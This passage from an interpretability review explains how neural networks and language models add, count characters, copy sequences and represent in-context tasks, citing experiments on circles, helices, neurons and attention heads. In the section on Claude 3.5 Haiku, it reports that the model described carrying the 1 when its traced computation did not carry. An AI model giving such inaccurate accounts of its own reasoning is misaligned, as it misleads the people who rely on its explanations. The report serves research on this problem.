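McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that all these networks follow a single, more abstract procedure. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about finding a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The numbers that meet the first condition are 3, 10, 17 and so on, those that meet the second are 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10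 is on both lists.

This works because 91 is 7 × 13. A prime such as 113 has no such factors, but a frequency can still narrow down the answer. In the example with p = 7, frequency 1 favors 2 and, less strongly, its neighbors 1 and 3. Frequency 2 puts the numbers around the circle in the order 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3, so the neighbors of 2 are 5 and 6. At frequency 3, the neighbors of 2 are 0 and 4. Each frequency picks out a different small group, and only 2 is in all of them. McCracken and colleagues call these groups approximate cosets, after exact cosets, which are sets of numbers that all leave the same remainder.

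The theory also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. If it uses m frequencies chosen at random, the right answer leads every rival by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, whenever

m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For p = 113, four frequencies give at least a 50% chance of a lead of 0.4. Making p ten times larger raises the number of frequencies needed by only about two. McCracken and colleagues found this logarithmic growth in both kinds of transformer and in networks without attention, for prime and non-prime p. They also found that replacing first-layer neurons with fitted waves generally didn't lower accuracy in networks of one to four layers. For p = 66, which has exact cosets, the networks tended to learn the corresponding frequencies.

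Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable number vectors are an exception and learn nearly all the frequencies instead of a few. McCracken and colleagues found that adding a layer or trainable vectors removes this difference, but they do not know why.

Whether this makes the clock and the pizza one algorithm depends on how detailed the description is. "Combine several approximate clues" describes both, but it does not predict that the pizza will be less accurate when adding numbers on opposite sides of a circle. Predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong requires the more detailed description.

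The method extends to multiplication with a change of coordinates. When p = 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. For example, 5 is 3⁵ and 4 is 3⁴. Multiplying 5 by 4 adds the exponents to give 3⁹, and because the powers repeat every six steps, the answer is 3³, or 6. Earlier work had found that networks trained on multiplication used every frequency, with no simple pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) instead analyzes a trained transformer using waves in the exponents. A network can therefore look disorganized even when its computation is simple in other coordinates.

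All these networks can build the circles into their number vectors because each token always stands for the same number. They could not do this if symbols changed meaning from one problem to the next. Waves also seem to be only part of how models trained on general text do arithmetic. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) found that wave-like directions accounted for 84% of the effect of their interventions in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 23% in Gemma4-12B-it.

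### Algorithmic cores

Decoding the network took a lot of manual work and a good guess about what to look for. *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) offers a more automatic method based on algorithmic cores. An algorithmic core is a small set of directions in a model's activations that is sufficient and necessary for a task and has an equivalent in independently trained models.

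To find one, Schiffman runs N inputs through the model and saves the activations at one layer in a matrix H. A second matrix, J, records how much each relevant output would change if the activations changed slightly. Multiplying the two and applying a singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix into its strongest components, gives

HJᵀ = UΣVᵀ

The strongest components correspond to directions along which the activations vary a lot and the output is sensitive to changes. The first r components form the candidate core. Schiffman then uses ablation to test whether the core is sufficient and necessary, and finally fits a matrix that describes how the activations move within it.

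The simplest test used sequences of four symbols that follow a fixed cycle. At each step, the symbol stayed the same with probability 0.75 and otherwise moved to the next one in the cycle. Three small transformers each had a three-dimensional core within their 64 dimensions. Keeping only the core left accuracy at 74.8%, close to the best possible 75%, and removing it reduced accuracy to about 25%. The three cores pointed in nearly perpendicular directions, but their contents matched closely after a change of coordinates. The fitted matrices also recovered the rule that generated the sequences. But ordinary principal component analysis found the same core, so this task does not show that the new method is needed.

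In modular addition with p = 53, cores formed when the networks grokked. The matrix for "add 1" turned into a set of rotations, although the method does not assume circles or waves. This is good independent support for Nanda and colleagues' account.

Unexpectedly, as training continued with weight decay, the cores grew from about 15 dimensions to 50, and the number of frequencies approached the maximum of 26. The number of dimensions sufficient for the task stayed about the same, so the extra ones were redundant copies. Weight decay favors these copies because it penalizes the squares of the weights. Getting a total of 1 from one frequency incurs a penalty of 1² = 1, while getting it from ten equal frequencies incurs a penalty of 10 × 0.1² = 0.1.

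This seems to conflict with the five frequencies in Nanda and colleagues' network, which also trained for a long time with weight decay. Part of the difference may be that Schiffman's networks had two layers and used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so favors redundancy. But turning off weight decay after grokking was enough to keep the cores compact. Schiffman's theory also predicts that grokking comes sooner with a larger p or stronger weight decay, and experiments confirmed both.

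Schiffman then looked for cores in six models trained on general text, from GPT-2 small to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. For subject–verb agreement, each model had a one-dimensional core in a late layer. When one model was given "The key next to the cabinets", reversing its activations along this dimension cut the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. Doing the same while generating text produced phrases such as "all men is created equal". Sentences' positions along the dimension were also correlated between model families, at 0.62 to 0.94.

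Arora and colleagues needed about 200 neurons to explain agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, which is compatible with a single axis if many neurons write to it. But the axis is close to what researchers get by subtracting the average activation for singular subjects from the average for plural ones. It shows where the models represent whether the subject is singular or plural, and that they use this information, but not how they pick out "key" as the subject and ignore "cabinets", which is the step that would need an algorithm.

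A harder task gets closer to that. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model has to name the person mentioned only once. A core at the last word alone was sufficient but not necessary, so Schiffman had to add a second core at the repeated name. Removing both, 16 to 143 dimensions in total, brought performance close to chance. When Schiffman altered the core at the repeated name, a fitted matrix that used only that core predicted 61 to 87% of the change in the core at the last word. After Schiffman aligned the models' coordinates, a matrix from one model still predicted an average of 60% of the change in another. This suggests that the models share a step of the computation as well as a stored variable, though the matrix doesn't capture how the models detect the repetition.

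## How models trained on general text add and count

The small networks that learned modular addition were trained only on that task. A model trained on general text encounters numbers as prices, dates and page references, and sums are a tiny part of what it has to predict. It still learns to add, and several groups have found circles inside it like those in the small networks, but the groups disagree about what the model does with these circles.

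### One number, several codes

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, all trained on general text. Each of these models reads a number below 100 as a single token. In GPT-J, the vectors for these numbers vary most along a direction that roughly follows their size. They also contain strong waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark added a wave with a period of 100, partly because it was strong and partly because people write numbers in base 10, and proposed

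vector at the number a ≈ a × (size direction) + sum over T = 2, 5, 10, 100 of [cos(2πa/T) × u_T + sin(2πa/T) × v_T]

where u_T and v_T are fixed vectors, two for each period. A point that goes round a circle while moving steadily along a line traces a helix, so they call this a generalized helix.

Here is what the formula gives for 36 and two other numbers, with positions on the circles as angles:

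| Part of the code | 36 | 37 | 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 36 | 37 | 46 |
| Circle of period 100 | 129.6° | 133.2° | 165.6° |
| Circle of period 10 | 216° | 252° | 216° |
| Circle of period 5 | 72° | 144° | 72° |
| Circle of period 2 | 0° | 180° | 0° |

The size and the largest circle are coarse, placing 36 and 37 so close together that they are hard to distinguish. The small circles separate 36 from 37 easily but give 36 and 46 exactly the same position. The model adds all five parts into one vector, and together they identify the number.

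Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, instead describe a code with a separate circle for each digit. The circle for the last digit is the same as the circle of period 10, but the circle for the tens digit differs from the circle of period 100. The numbers 39 and 40 are 3.6 degrees apart on the circle of period 100 and 36 degrees apart on the circle for the tens digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark consider the causal evidence for the digit circles limited.

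To test whether models use the helix, the researchers gave GPT-J a sum and replaced the vector at its first number with either the real vector for another number or an approximation of it. They measured how much this raised the score of the answer to the new sum. The real vector raised it by 8.34 at the best layer, the helix by 7.21, the nine strongest directions from principal component analysis by 6.13, and a polynomial with as many terms as the helix by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect.

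The helix did worse than principal components when the model had to multiply by 1.5, divide by 5 and round down, or solve x − a = 0. So the vector probably contains other information about the number that matters more for those tasks than for addition.

### A wave is not always a usable code

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found waves of period 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, in simple word embeddings, and even in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text. The waves presumably appear in the count because people write round numbers more often than others.

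The vectors can contain a wave even when the last digit cannot be read from them. Suppose a model stored each number below 100 only as the sum of its digits. The sum would rise for ten numbers and then drop back, producing a strong wave of period 10. But 27, 36 and 45 would all be stored as 9, so no probe could recover the last digit. Fu and colleagues proved that such cases exist for any period.

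The researchers also trained several models of about 300 million parameters on the same text. A linear probe for the last digit scored 85 on a transformer's number vectors, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. It scored about 0 on those of an LSTM, an older kind of network, although the LSTM had the stronger wave of period 10. When the researchers replaced every number in the training text with a random one, drawn with the same overall frequencies, the transformer's waves remained but the probe fell to chance. Number frequencies alone can therefore produce the waves, but a model has to learn from the contexts in which numbers appear before a linear probe can read the last digit.

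### Adding by turning

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) argued in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* that models use these waves to add. According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, the paper's main evidence came from a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on addition, and its results for larger models without that fine-tuning were only preliminary.

Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that ordinary models add with the "clock" procedure from the small networks, by adding angles on each circle. For 36 + 59 this gives, after removing full turns:

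| Circle | 36 | 59 | Total | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95, 195, 295 … |
| Period 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| Period 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | multiple of 5 |
| Period 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |

The size part rules out 195. The largest circle points to 95, but 94 and 96 are only 3.6 degrees away, so a little noise could produce either. The circle of period 2 puts both on the opposite side from 95.

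Kantamneni and Tegmark looked most closely at GPT-J, where attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers, a and b, to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into scores for the answer. At some layers, patching in a nine-term helix for a + b restored the right answer better than patching in 27 principal components. With about 1% of its MLP neurons, GPT-J could still complete 80% of the sums. It kept about three-quarters of that performance when the researchers replaced these neurons' inputs with fitted waves in a, b and a + b.

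However, they could not isolate the step that combines two helices into one. They suspect that the model uses the trigonometric identities, but they observed only a helix for each input number and a helix for the sum. The helix for the sum also mattered less in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models.

### A collection of rules

Nikankin and colleagues also studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, as well as two Llama 3 models, and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. In Llama3-8B, they took the 200 most important neurons in each of the last 16 layers and compared the arithmetic problems that activated each neuron with simple rules, such as that the result lies in some range, the first number is even, or the two numbers are equal. They counted a neuron as matching a rule if the rule covered more than 60% of the problems that activated the neuron most. For each arithmetic operation, 91% of the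 neurons matched at least one rule.

Ablating all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems it covers from 95% to an average of 66%, and lowered it less on other problems. Ablating neurons for several of the rules that apply to a problem lowered accuracy much more. In Pythia-6.9B, ablating 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training that the researchers tested. The rules developed gradually, and the researchers found no sign that they had replaced an earlier method.

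On average, more of the neurons applied to the problems Llama3-8B got wrong than to those it got right, so its errors did not come from a lack of relevant rules. However, the neurons raised the score of the correct answer slightly less on the problems it got wrong.

Much of this disagreement is about how to describe the same neurons. A neuron that reads the circle of period 10 is most active for numbers with a particular last digit, and one that reads a number's size or the largest circle is active over a range of numbers. Nikankin and colleagues would call both neurons heuristics, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would say that both read the helix. The substantive disagreement is over whether the neurons jointly build the sum as a quantity that later layers use, or whether each one separately raises the scores of the answers that fit its rule.

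### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used attribution graphs to trace this sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. They found two parallel paths. One uses approximate sizes to estimate the sum at around 92. The other uses only the last digits and has features for particular pairs, including one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. This path determines that the answer ends in 5.

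The number ending in 5 that is nearest to 92 is 95. Combining the paths this way gives the right answer whenever the estimate is within 4 of the true sum, and the model never has to carry a 1.

When asked how it had got the answer, Claude described the method taught in school, including carrying the 1, which does not match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people had written, and learned to add separately, through weight adjustments that improved its predictions. Ordinary training does not require the model's explanation to match the method it uses.

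The pair features resemble rows of a lookup table, and they can also be active outside written sums. The feature for 6 and 9, for example, was active in some lists of academic references, where the model apparently had to work out a journal's year from its volume number. The evidence comes from a small number of graphs. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose to present the successes.

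### Six months after August

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and then converting 14 to February. Llama 3 models also arrange the months in a circle, so they could in principle turn that circle instead, much as a small network trained with p = 12 would.

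To test this by patching, the researchers trained a method to find a few directions at the last token that control the answer, then copied the values along those directions from one prompt to another:

- Copying from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February". Such swaps worked about as often as the model normally gets these questions right.
- Copying from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum made it answer 14. Swaps in this direction gave the predicted number, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never produced a month.
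- Questions with the same answer but different sums gave different numbers. For example, sums of 9 and 21 both lead to September, but patching them into an addition problem produced 9 and 21.

The model often had the right sum even when it gave the wrong month. For example, it got "twenty months after October" wrong, but patching could reveal the correct sum, 30. Across the months questions it got wrong, the patched sum was correct in 63% of interventions.

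Feucht and colleagues traced the addition in layer 18 to 28 of the layer's 14,336 neurons. Ablating these cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while ablating all the other neurons in the layer cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to the circle with the same period. The model uses the same neurons for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers, and has no groups with a period of 12 for months or 7 for weekdays. Two of the neurons track whether a sum is odd or even. Ablating just those two shifted probability towards neighbouring answers, as the table for 36 + 59 would suggest.

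Llama's neurons are gated, so each multiplies two values computed from the residual stream. In the questions about months, days and hours, one value depended mainly on the starting point and the other mainly on the number to add in about 17 of the 28 neurons. Their product therefore combines information about both, as the trigonometric identities require. In plain sums, however, both values depended on both numbers, so the exact formula is still unknown.

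These experiments are the best evidence so far that a model trained on general text computes an intermediate quantity when it adds. Each neuron alone resembles a heuristic, but together the neurons produce a sum that the model can use for different tasks. However, to steer the model's answers through the circles alone, the researchers had to make the waves ten times their usual size, so the circles may not be all that matters. They also do not know how the model gets from 14 to February. And the result comes from one model, which could not reliably calculate remainders after dividing by 7, 12 or 24 when asked directly.

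It is also compatible with the circle of weekdays that Engels and colleagues found. Their interventions changed the model's representation of the day in early layers, at the word itself, before the addition. Feucht and colleagues found no circle for the answer at the last token until layers 22 to 25, after the addition.

### The same sum in other forms

A procedure for adding should work whether the sum appears as symbols, in a story or in a computer program. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested this with three Llama 3 models. Form affected the accuracy of the smallest model, which solved 21% of a set of multiplication problems written in symbols but 73% of the same problems written in Python code.

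The researchers ranked neurons by importance separately for symbols, word problems and code, and found a small set that was important in all three. For problems that the largest model, Llama-3-8B, got right in one form but wrong in another, they copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85% of those in multiplication, while copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none.

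Naganna and colleagues conclude that the model uses one circuit that is sometimes in the wrong state. That may be right, but the 97% is weaker evidence than it looks. The copied neurons are late ones at the last token, and in a successful run they already promote the correct answer, so copying them may insert the answer regardless of what caused the failure. The more useful finding is that the same neurons matter in all three forms. Their roles were similar but often not identical: on average, only 30.6% of the shared neurons had the same classification in every form, and even for addition the figure was 53.9%.

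Juan and colleagues compared typed sums with pictures of sums in Gemma4-12B-it. For each kind of input, they found 22 directions that control the answer. Using the text directions on pictures, or the reverse, had only 53.2% of the effect of using the matching ones. Rotating and rescaling the directions raised this to 91.4% on problems not used to fit the rotation. So the model arranges results in the same pattern for text and pictures, but along different directions. This doesn't show that the model computes them in the same way, because the directions come from layer 43 of 48, when the answer is nearly ready.

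Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time, and 13 of the 22 directions have almost no effect on the digit it is about to write but do affect the one after it. The researchers took pairs of numbers that begin with the same digit, such as 52 and 57, and swapped the values along only those 13 directions. The first digit stayed the same, and the second changed to the other number's second digit in 77.6% of cases. Gemma has therefore computed the whole answer before it writes the first digit. Wave-like directions explain much less of the effect in Gemma than in Llama, so this common frame may not be a helix.

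Models that are good at arithmetic may also divide the work differently from models that are bad at it. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, compared GPT-NeoX-20B, which can add well, with GPT-2 XL, which can't. Using the logit lens, they found that attention in GPT-NeoX brings the numbers to the last token and the MLPs combine them. GPT-2 XL had no such clear division. The comparison covers only two models, from 2022 and 2019, so it is hard to tell whether this division makes a model good at arithmetic.

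In GPT-NeoX, the logit lens often showed only one of the two numbers at the last token. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the model treats this number as the input to a function and holds the other in a less visible form. A simpler possibility is that both numbers are present but the logit lens misses one, because it can be unreliable in earlier layers.

### Counting the characters in a line

The numbers in a sum are given in the text, but some predictions depend on numbers the model has to work out itself. Old emails, court rulings and source code often have lines of limited width. To predict where a line will end, a model has to work out how many characters the line has so far, how wide the lines are, and how long the next word is, because the tokens don't include these numbers.

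In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In their main example, lines hold up to 50 characters and the current one has 42. The next word should be "aluminum", which needs ten characters including the space before it and the full stop after it. Only eight characters are left, so the model starts a new line.

The model represents the character count as a position on a curve. Ten features each cover a stretch of it. One, for instance, is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. The average vectors for counts from 1 to 150 lie along this curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. Because the curve bends through these dimensions, the vectors can have similar lengths while neighbouring counts stay separate. A straight line with 150 clearly separated points would need some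 very long vectors, and giving every count its own dimension would use too many dimensions. A linear probe could still predict the count almost perfectly, even though the counts don't lie on a straight line.

The count begins as an estimate. In the first layer, five important attention heads attend to the start of the line, each covering a different range of distances. They contribute roughly four characters per token, the average length, adjusted when recent tokens are longer or shorter than usual. The sum of their outputs produces the curve, which no single head can produce alone. Heads in the second layer then refine the estimate, though probes after that layer were still typically off by about five characters.

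The model measures the width of earlier lines in a similar way and stores it at the tokens that end them. To compare the two numbers, it uses attention. A "boundary head" turns the count at the current token into a query and the width at an earlier line's end into a key. Its matrices rotate the two curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width:

query for count i · key for width k is largest when k = i + a small offset

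The head therefore attends strongly to the earlier line's end only when the current line is nearly full, and the same rotation works for lines of any width. This is another advantage of a curve, because if count and width were both on straight lines, their product would keep growing as the line got longer, with no peak near the end.

One boundary head is not precise enough. For example, one head's output is about the same with 5 characters left as with 17. The model uses several heads with different offsets, and the sum of their outputs has a separate position for each number of characters remaining.

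Finally, the model has to compare the space left with the length of the word it expects to write. Late in the network, these two quantities vary along nearly perpendicular directions, so one weighted sum is enough:

start a new line if (characters remaining − length of next word) is below zero

For "aluminum" this is 8 − 10 = −2. On real text, a dividing line of this kind scored 0.91 at separating the places where a new line should start from the others, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Some of the remaining error comes from Claude not knowing what the next word will be.

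Gurnee and colleagues tested this account by changing the quantities inside the model. When they removed the six dimensions that hold the character count, predictions got much worse where a new line should start and barely changed elsewhere. They also replaced the count of 42 in the "aluminum" example with other values, without changing the text. Changing only those six dimensions was enough to change whether the model started a new line. Both tests also worked on the two dimensions for the number of characters remaining.

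In another test, the researchers inserted "@@" into the text of the "aluminum" example without changing the length of the lines. "@@" can mark a starting point in records of changes to computer code, and some of the heads that attend to the start of a line also attend to it. The insertion diverted these heads' attention and disrupted the prediction of a new line. The researchers then tried 180 pairs of characters. Most had only a moderate effect, and the few that seriously disrupted the prediction were mostly code symbols, such as ">>" and "}}". Pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads generally disrupted the prediction more.

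Like an algorithm, the mechanism computes intermediate quantities, and the same steps work for many line widths. But its first step is a rough estimate that a stray symbol can disrupt. Researchers have not yet explained some parts of the mechanism, including how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines and what it does when the next word takes more than one token.

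## Operations that work whatever the content

A model can store a number's position on a circle in its weights because the number means the same thing in every text. But much of what a model reads has no fixed meaning. A novel can invent a surname, and a puzzle can use the letter k for a length on one line and a price on the next. To predict such text, a model needs operations that work on whatever tokens the text contains.

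### Induction heads

The best-known operation of this kind continues a repeated sequence. If a text contains token A followed by token B, and A appears again later, the model predicts B. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) studies the attention heads responsible, known as induction heads.

Take the words "Marsk Tolvey left early and Marsk", with an invented name, and suppose that each word is one token. The circuit uses two heads in different layers. In the earlier layer, a head at each position attends to the position just before it and adds that position's token to the stream:

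| Token at this position | Marsk | Tolvey | left | early | and | Marsk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token copied from the position before | none | Marsk | Tolvey | left | early | and |

In the later layer, the induction head makes a query from the current token, the second "Marsk", and keys from the copied tokens in the bottom row. Only the key at "Tolvey" matches, so the head copies "Tolvey", which raises that token's score.

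This operation needs at least two layers. A single head at the second "Marsk" could attend to the first "Marsk", but the vector there contains nothing about "Tolvey", because information cannot move from later tokens to earlier ones. The head has to attend to "Tolvey" itself, and it can pick out "Tolvey" only if an earlier layer has stored at that position which token came before it.

The weights contain nothing about this pair of names. In an idealized version of the circuit, the attention score is

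score for position j ≈ (vector of the current token) · (vector of the token copied to j)

A vector with hundreds of dimensions has a much larger dot product with itself than with an unrelated vector, because unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular. The same weights can therefore match any token with an earlier copy of itself, including tokens that have never appeared together. A lookup table would instead need an entry for every pair of tokens, or about 2.5 billion entries for GPT-2's vocabulary.

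*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested how much models depend on induction heads to learn patterns in artificial token sequences. With all of these heads switched off, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted the next token no better than chance. A 3-billion-parameter model stayed above chance but did much worse than before. Switching off the same number of other randomly chosen heads had little effect.

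Ordinary text is harder because one token can have several continuations. If an article mentions both New York and New Orleans, matching "New" alone doesn't determine what comes next. Some heads deal with this by matching several preceding tokens instead of one.

Training seems to reach the two-head circuit by a fairly simple route. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analyzed a modified transformer on a minimal copying task. They proved that training could move the weights in only 19 independent directions, and found that three of these accounted for how the induction head appeared. The time the head took to appear grew with the square of the text's length.

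### Moving a task into another text

An induction head can only copy what is already in the text. After "hot: cold, tall: short, early:" the next word should be "late", which isn't in the prompt. The model has to work out the task from the examples and apply it to a new word. Picking up a task from a prompt, with no change to the weights, is an example of in-context learning.

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for where models represent the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. They first ran a model on many prompts with correct examples and averaged each attention head's output at the last token. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that "hot" might be paired with "short" and the prompt no longer demonstrated a task. On these shuffled prompts, they replaced one head's output at a time with its average from the correct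 prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

A few heads had most of the effect across many tasks. In GPT-J the researchers kept 10 of 448, and in Llama 2 70B they kept 100 of 5,120. Adding up these heads' average outputs gives the function vector for a task:

function vector = sum over the chosen heads of (average output on that task)

They then added this vector to the stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers. The new prompt contained either shuffled examples or just the word to transform:

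| Model | Shuffled examples | The same, with the vector | Word alone | The same, with the vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These accuracies are averages over six tasks, including giving a word's opposite, translating a word into French and naming a country's capital. They cover only the questions the model answers correctly after ten good examples. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. With the prompt 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means', GPT-J gave the opposite of x in 0.3% of cases without the vector for opposites and 67.7% with it.

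The vector is the same for every word, so it cannot contain the answer. It also has little effect when researchers add it in late layers, presumably because too few layers remain to carry out the task. Todd and colleagues tested whether the vector works only by promoting a certain kind of output, which seemed possible because the vector for capitals, read with the logit lens, gives "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris". They built new vectors that promoted the same 100 top tokens as the originals. With these, accuracy on single words fell from 48.2% to 4.8% for opposites, but only from 83.2% to 58.1% for capitals, so promoting the right kind of word explains much more of the effect for capitals.

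The researchers also tried combining tasks by adding and subtracting their vectors. Given the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", one task is to copy the last country, another is to name the capital of the first, and a third is to copy the first. Adding the first two vectors and subtracting the third should produce a vector for naming the capital of the last country, Paris. With this vector, GPT-J answered correctly 60% of the time, compared with 32% when it saw ten examples of the combined task. But when the combined task was to translate the last word into French, the same method was correct only 6% of the time, compared with 45% with ten examples. Combinations of task vectors therefore need to be tested case by case, much like the steering vectors that Hewitt combined.

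These function vectors are averages over many prompts, so they could hide differences between prompts. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) instead extracts a separate vector from each prompt, which makes it possible to study how a particular set of examples produces its own representation of the task.

### A filter for lists

A function vector is part of the output of attention heads. A model can also represent its task in a head's query, which determines where the head attends. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) found this in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had to pick an item from a list, such as the only fruit. At the last token of the prompt, certain heads in the middle layers attended to the item that met the condition.

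The researchers tested what the query contains with two prompts that had different lists. One asked for a fruit, and the other asked for a vehicle but also listed a fruit. When they copied a head's query from the first prompt into the second, the head's attention in the second prompt moved from the vehicle to the fruit. The copied query could not have contained that particular fruit, because the first list had a different one.

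Changing one head often didn't change the model's answer, because other heads compensated. The researchers therefore trained a method to select a small set of heads, and it chose 79, under 2% of the total. Copying the queries of all 79 made the model prefer the fruit to every other item in the new list in 86.3% of tests. The figure was still 80% when the first list contained no fruit. Adding the queries for "fruit" and "vehicle" together made the model select a fruit or a vehicle in 65% of tests.

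The model matches the query against keys, which encode each item's meaning. When the researchers copied the "fruit" query and also swapped the keys of the fruit and an unrelated item, the model chose the unrelated item in 78.3% of tests.

The queries still worked when the two prompts presented their lists in different formats or languages. The same heads, which were chosen using objects, scored 83.6% on finding a person by profession, 57.6% on finding a landmark by country, and 50.4% on finding a person by nationality, but 4.1% on rhyming words. So the heads can apply many different conditions, but only ones about meaning.

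The model needs these heads for some tasks more than others. Ablating the heads chosen for each task reduced accuracy from 100% to 22.5% on picking an item and to 13.1% on picking the first item that met a condition, while ablating random heads made almost no difference. But accuracy fell only to 89.8% on counting the matching items and to 98.6% on saying whether there were any, so the model must have other ways to do these two tasks.

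Copying the query hardly changes the answer if the question comes before the list. The model can then check each item as it reads it and store the result at the item, so it doesn't need to filter the list at the end. Sharma and colleagues tested this explanation by rearranging the stored results. They took several prompts with the same list but different questions, and replaced each item's activations with those from one of these prompts. For one item, they used a prompt where it was the right answer, and for every other item, a prompt where it was not. The model then chose the one item with a right answer's activations, even though that item answered neither the question in the prompt nor another question whose representation they had copied in.

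Programmers would recognize the two methods as lazy evaluation, which computes something when it is needed, and eager evaluation, which computes it as soon as possible. A circuit that interpretability researchers find with one prompt format may not be the one the model uses after a small change in wording.

### Variables in place of tokens

Some patterns depend only on which tokens are the same. In "iac ilege iac, ptest yi ptest, ks ixe", the first two groups have the form ABA, so the next token should be "ks". An ordinary induction head cannot predict this, since neither "ks" nor "ixe" has appeared before. A function vector for "repeat the first item" would help, but the model first has to infer that rule from the examples.

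Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, proposed that models do this in three stages:

1. In early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" at the third token of each group attend to the earlier copy of the same token. They copy its position in the group, not its identity. At the second "iac" the result is roughly "same as the first", or A.
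2. In middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" at the end of the prompt attend to the third token of each completed group and predict that the next variable is also A.
3. In late layers, "retrieval heads" find the token that has the role of A in the current group and copy it, giving "ks".

They tested this mainly on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which completed 95% of such patterns correctly after two examples. The patching experiment used pairs of prompts like these:

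| Prompt | Rule | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| iac ilege iac, ptest yi ptest, ks ixe | ABA | ks |
| ilege iac iac, yi ptest ptest, ixe ks | ABB | ks |

Both prompts have the same answer, and their completed groups end in the same tokens, but "iac" has the role of A in the first prompt and B in the second. If a head represents only tokens, copying its output from the second prompt into the first should leave the answer as "ks". If it represents the role, the model should retrieve B from the first prompt and answer "ixe", which is wrong for both prompts.

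Patching had the predicted effect at the ends of the completed groups in early layers, and at the end of the prompt in middle layers. A second experiment, which kept the rule but swapped the last two tokens, located the retrieval heads in later layers. Ablating the most important heads of any one type quickly brought the probability of the right answer to zero. Ablating the least important heads from the same layers brought it to zero only after almost all the heads in the model had been ablated.

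How strongly a head acted as a symbolic induction head correlated weakly with how strongly it acted as an ordinary induction head (0.13), but strongly with how much it contributed to function vectors (0.82). So in this task, a function vector may be little more than the predicted variable.

An extended version of the work covers 13 models and adds analogies between strings of letters and between words. The three stages appeared in the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, but the results for GPT-2 were less clear. The "variables" are not fully abstract, however, because the heads' outputs still contain some information about the particular tokens. Yang and colleagues therefore describe the models as approximating symbol processing, which might help explain why the models' reasoning sometimes depends on the subject matter.

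Transformers can in principle perform more elaborate operations of this kind. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) shows explicitly how a transformer could learn from one example to turn "x was V by y" into "V (y, x)", whatever phrases x and y stand for.

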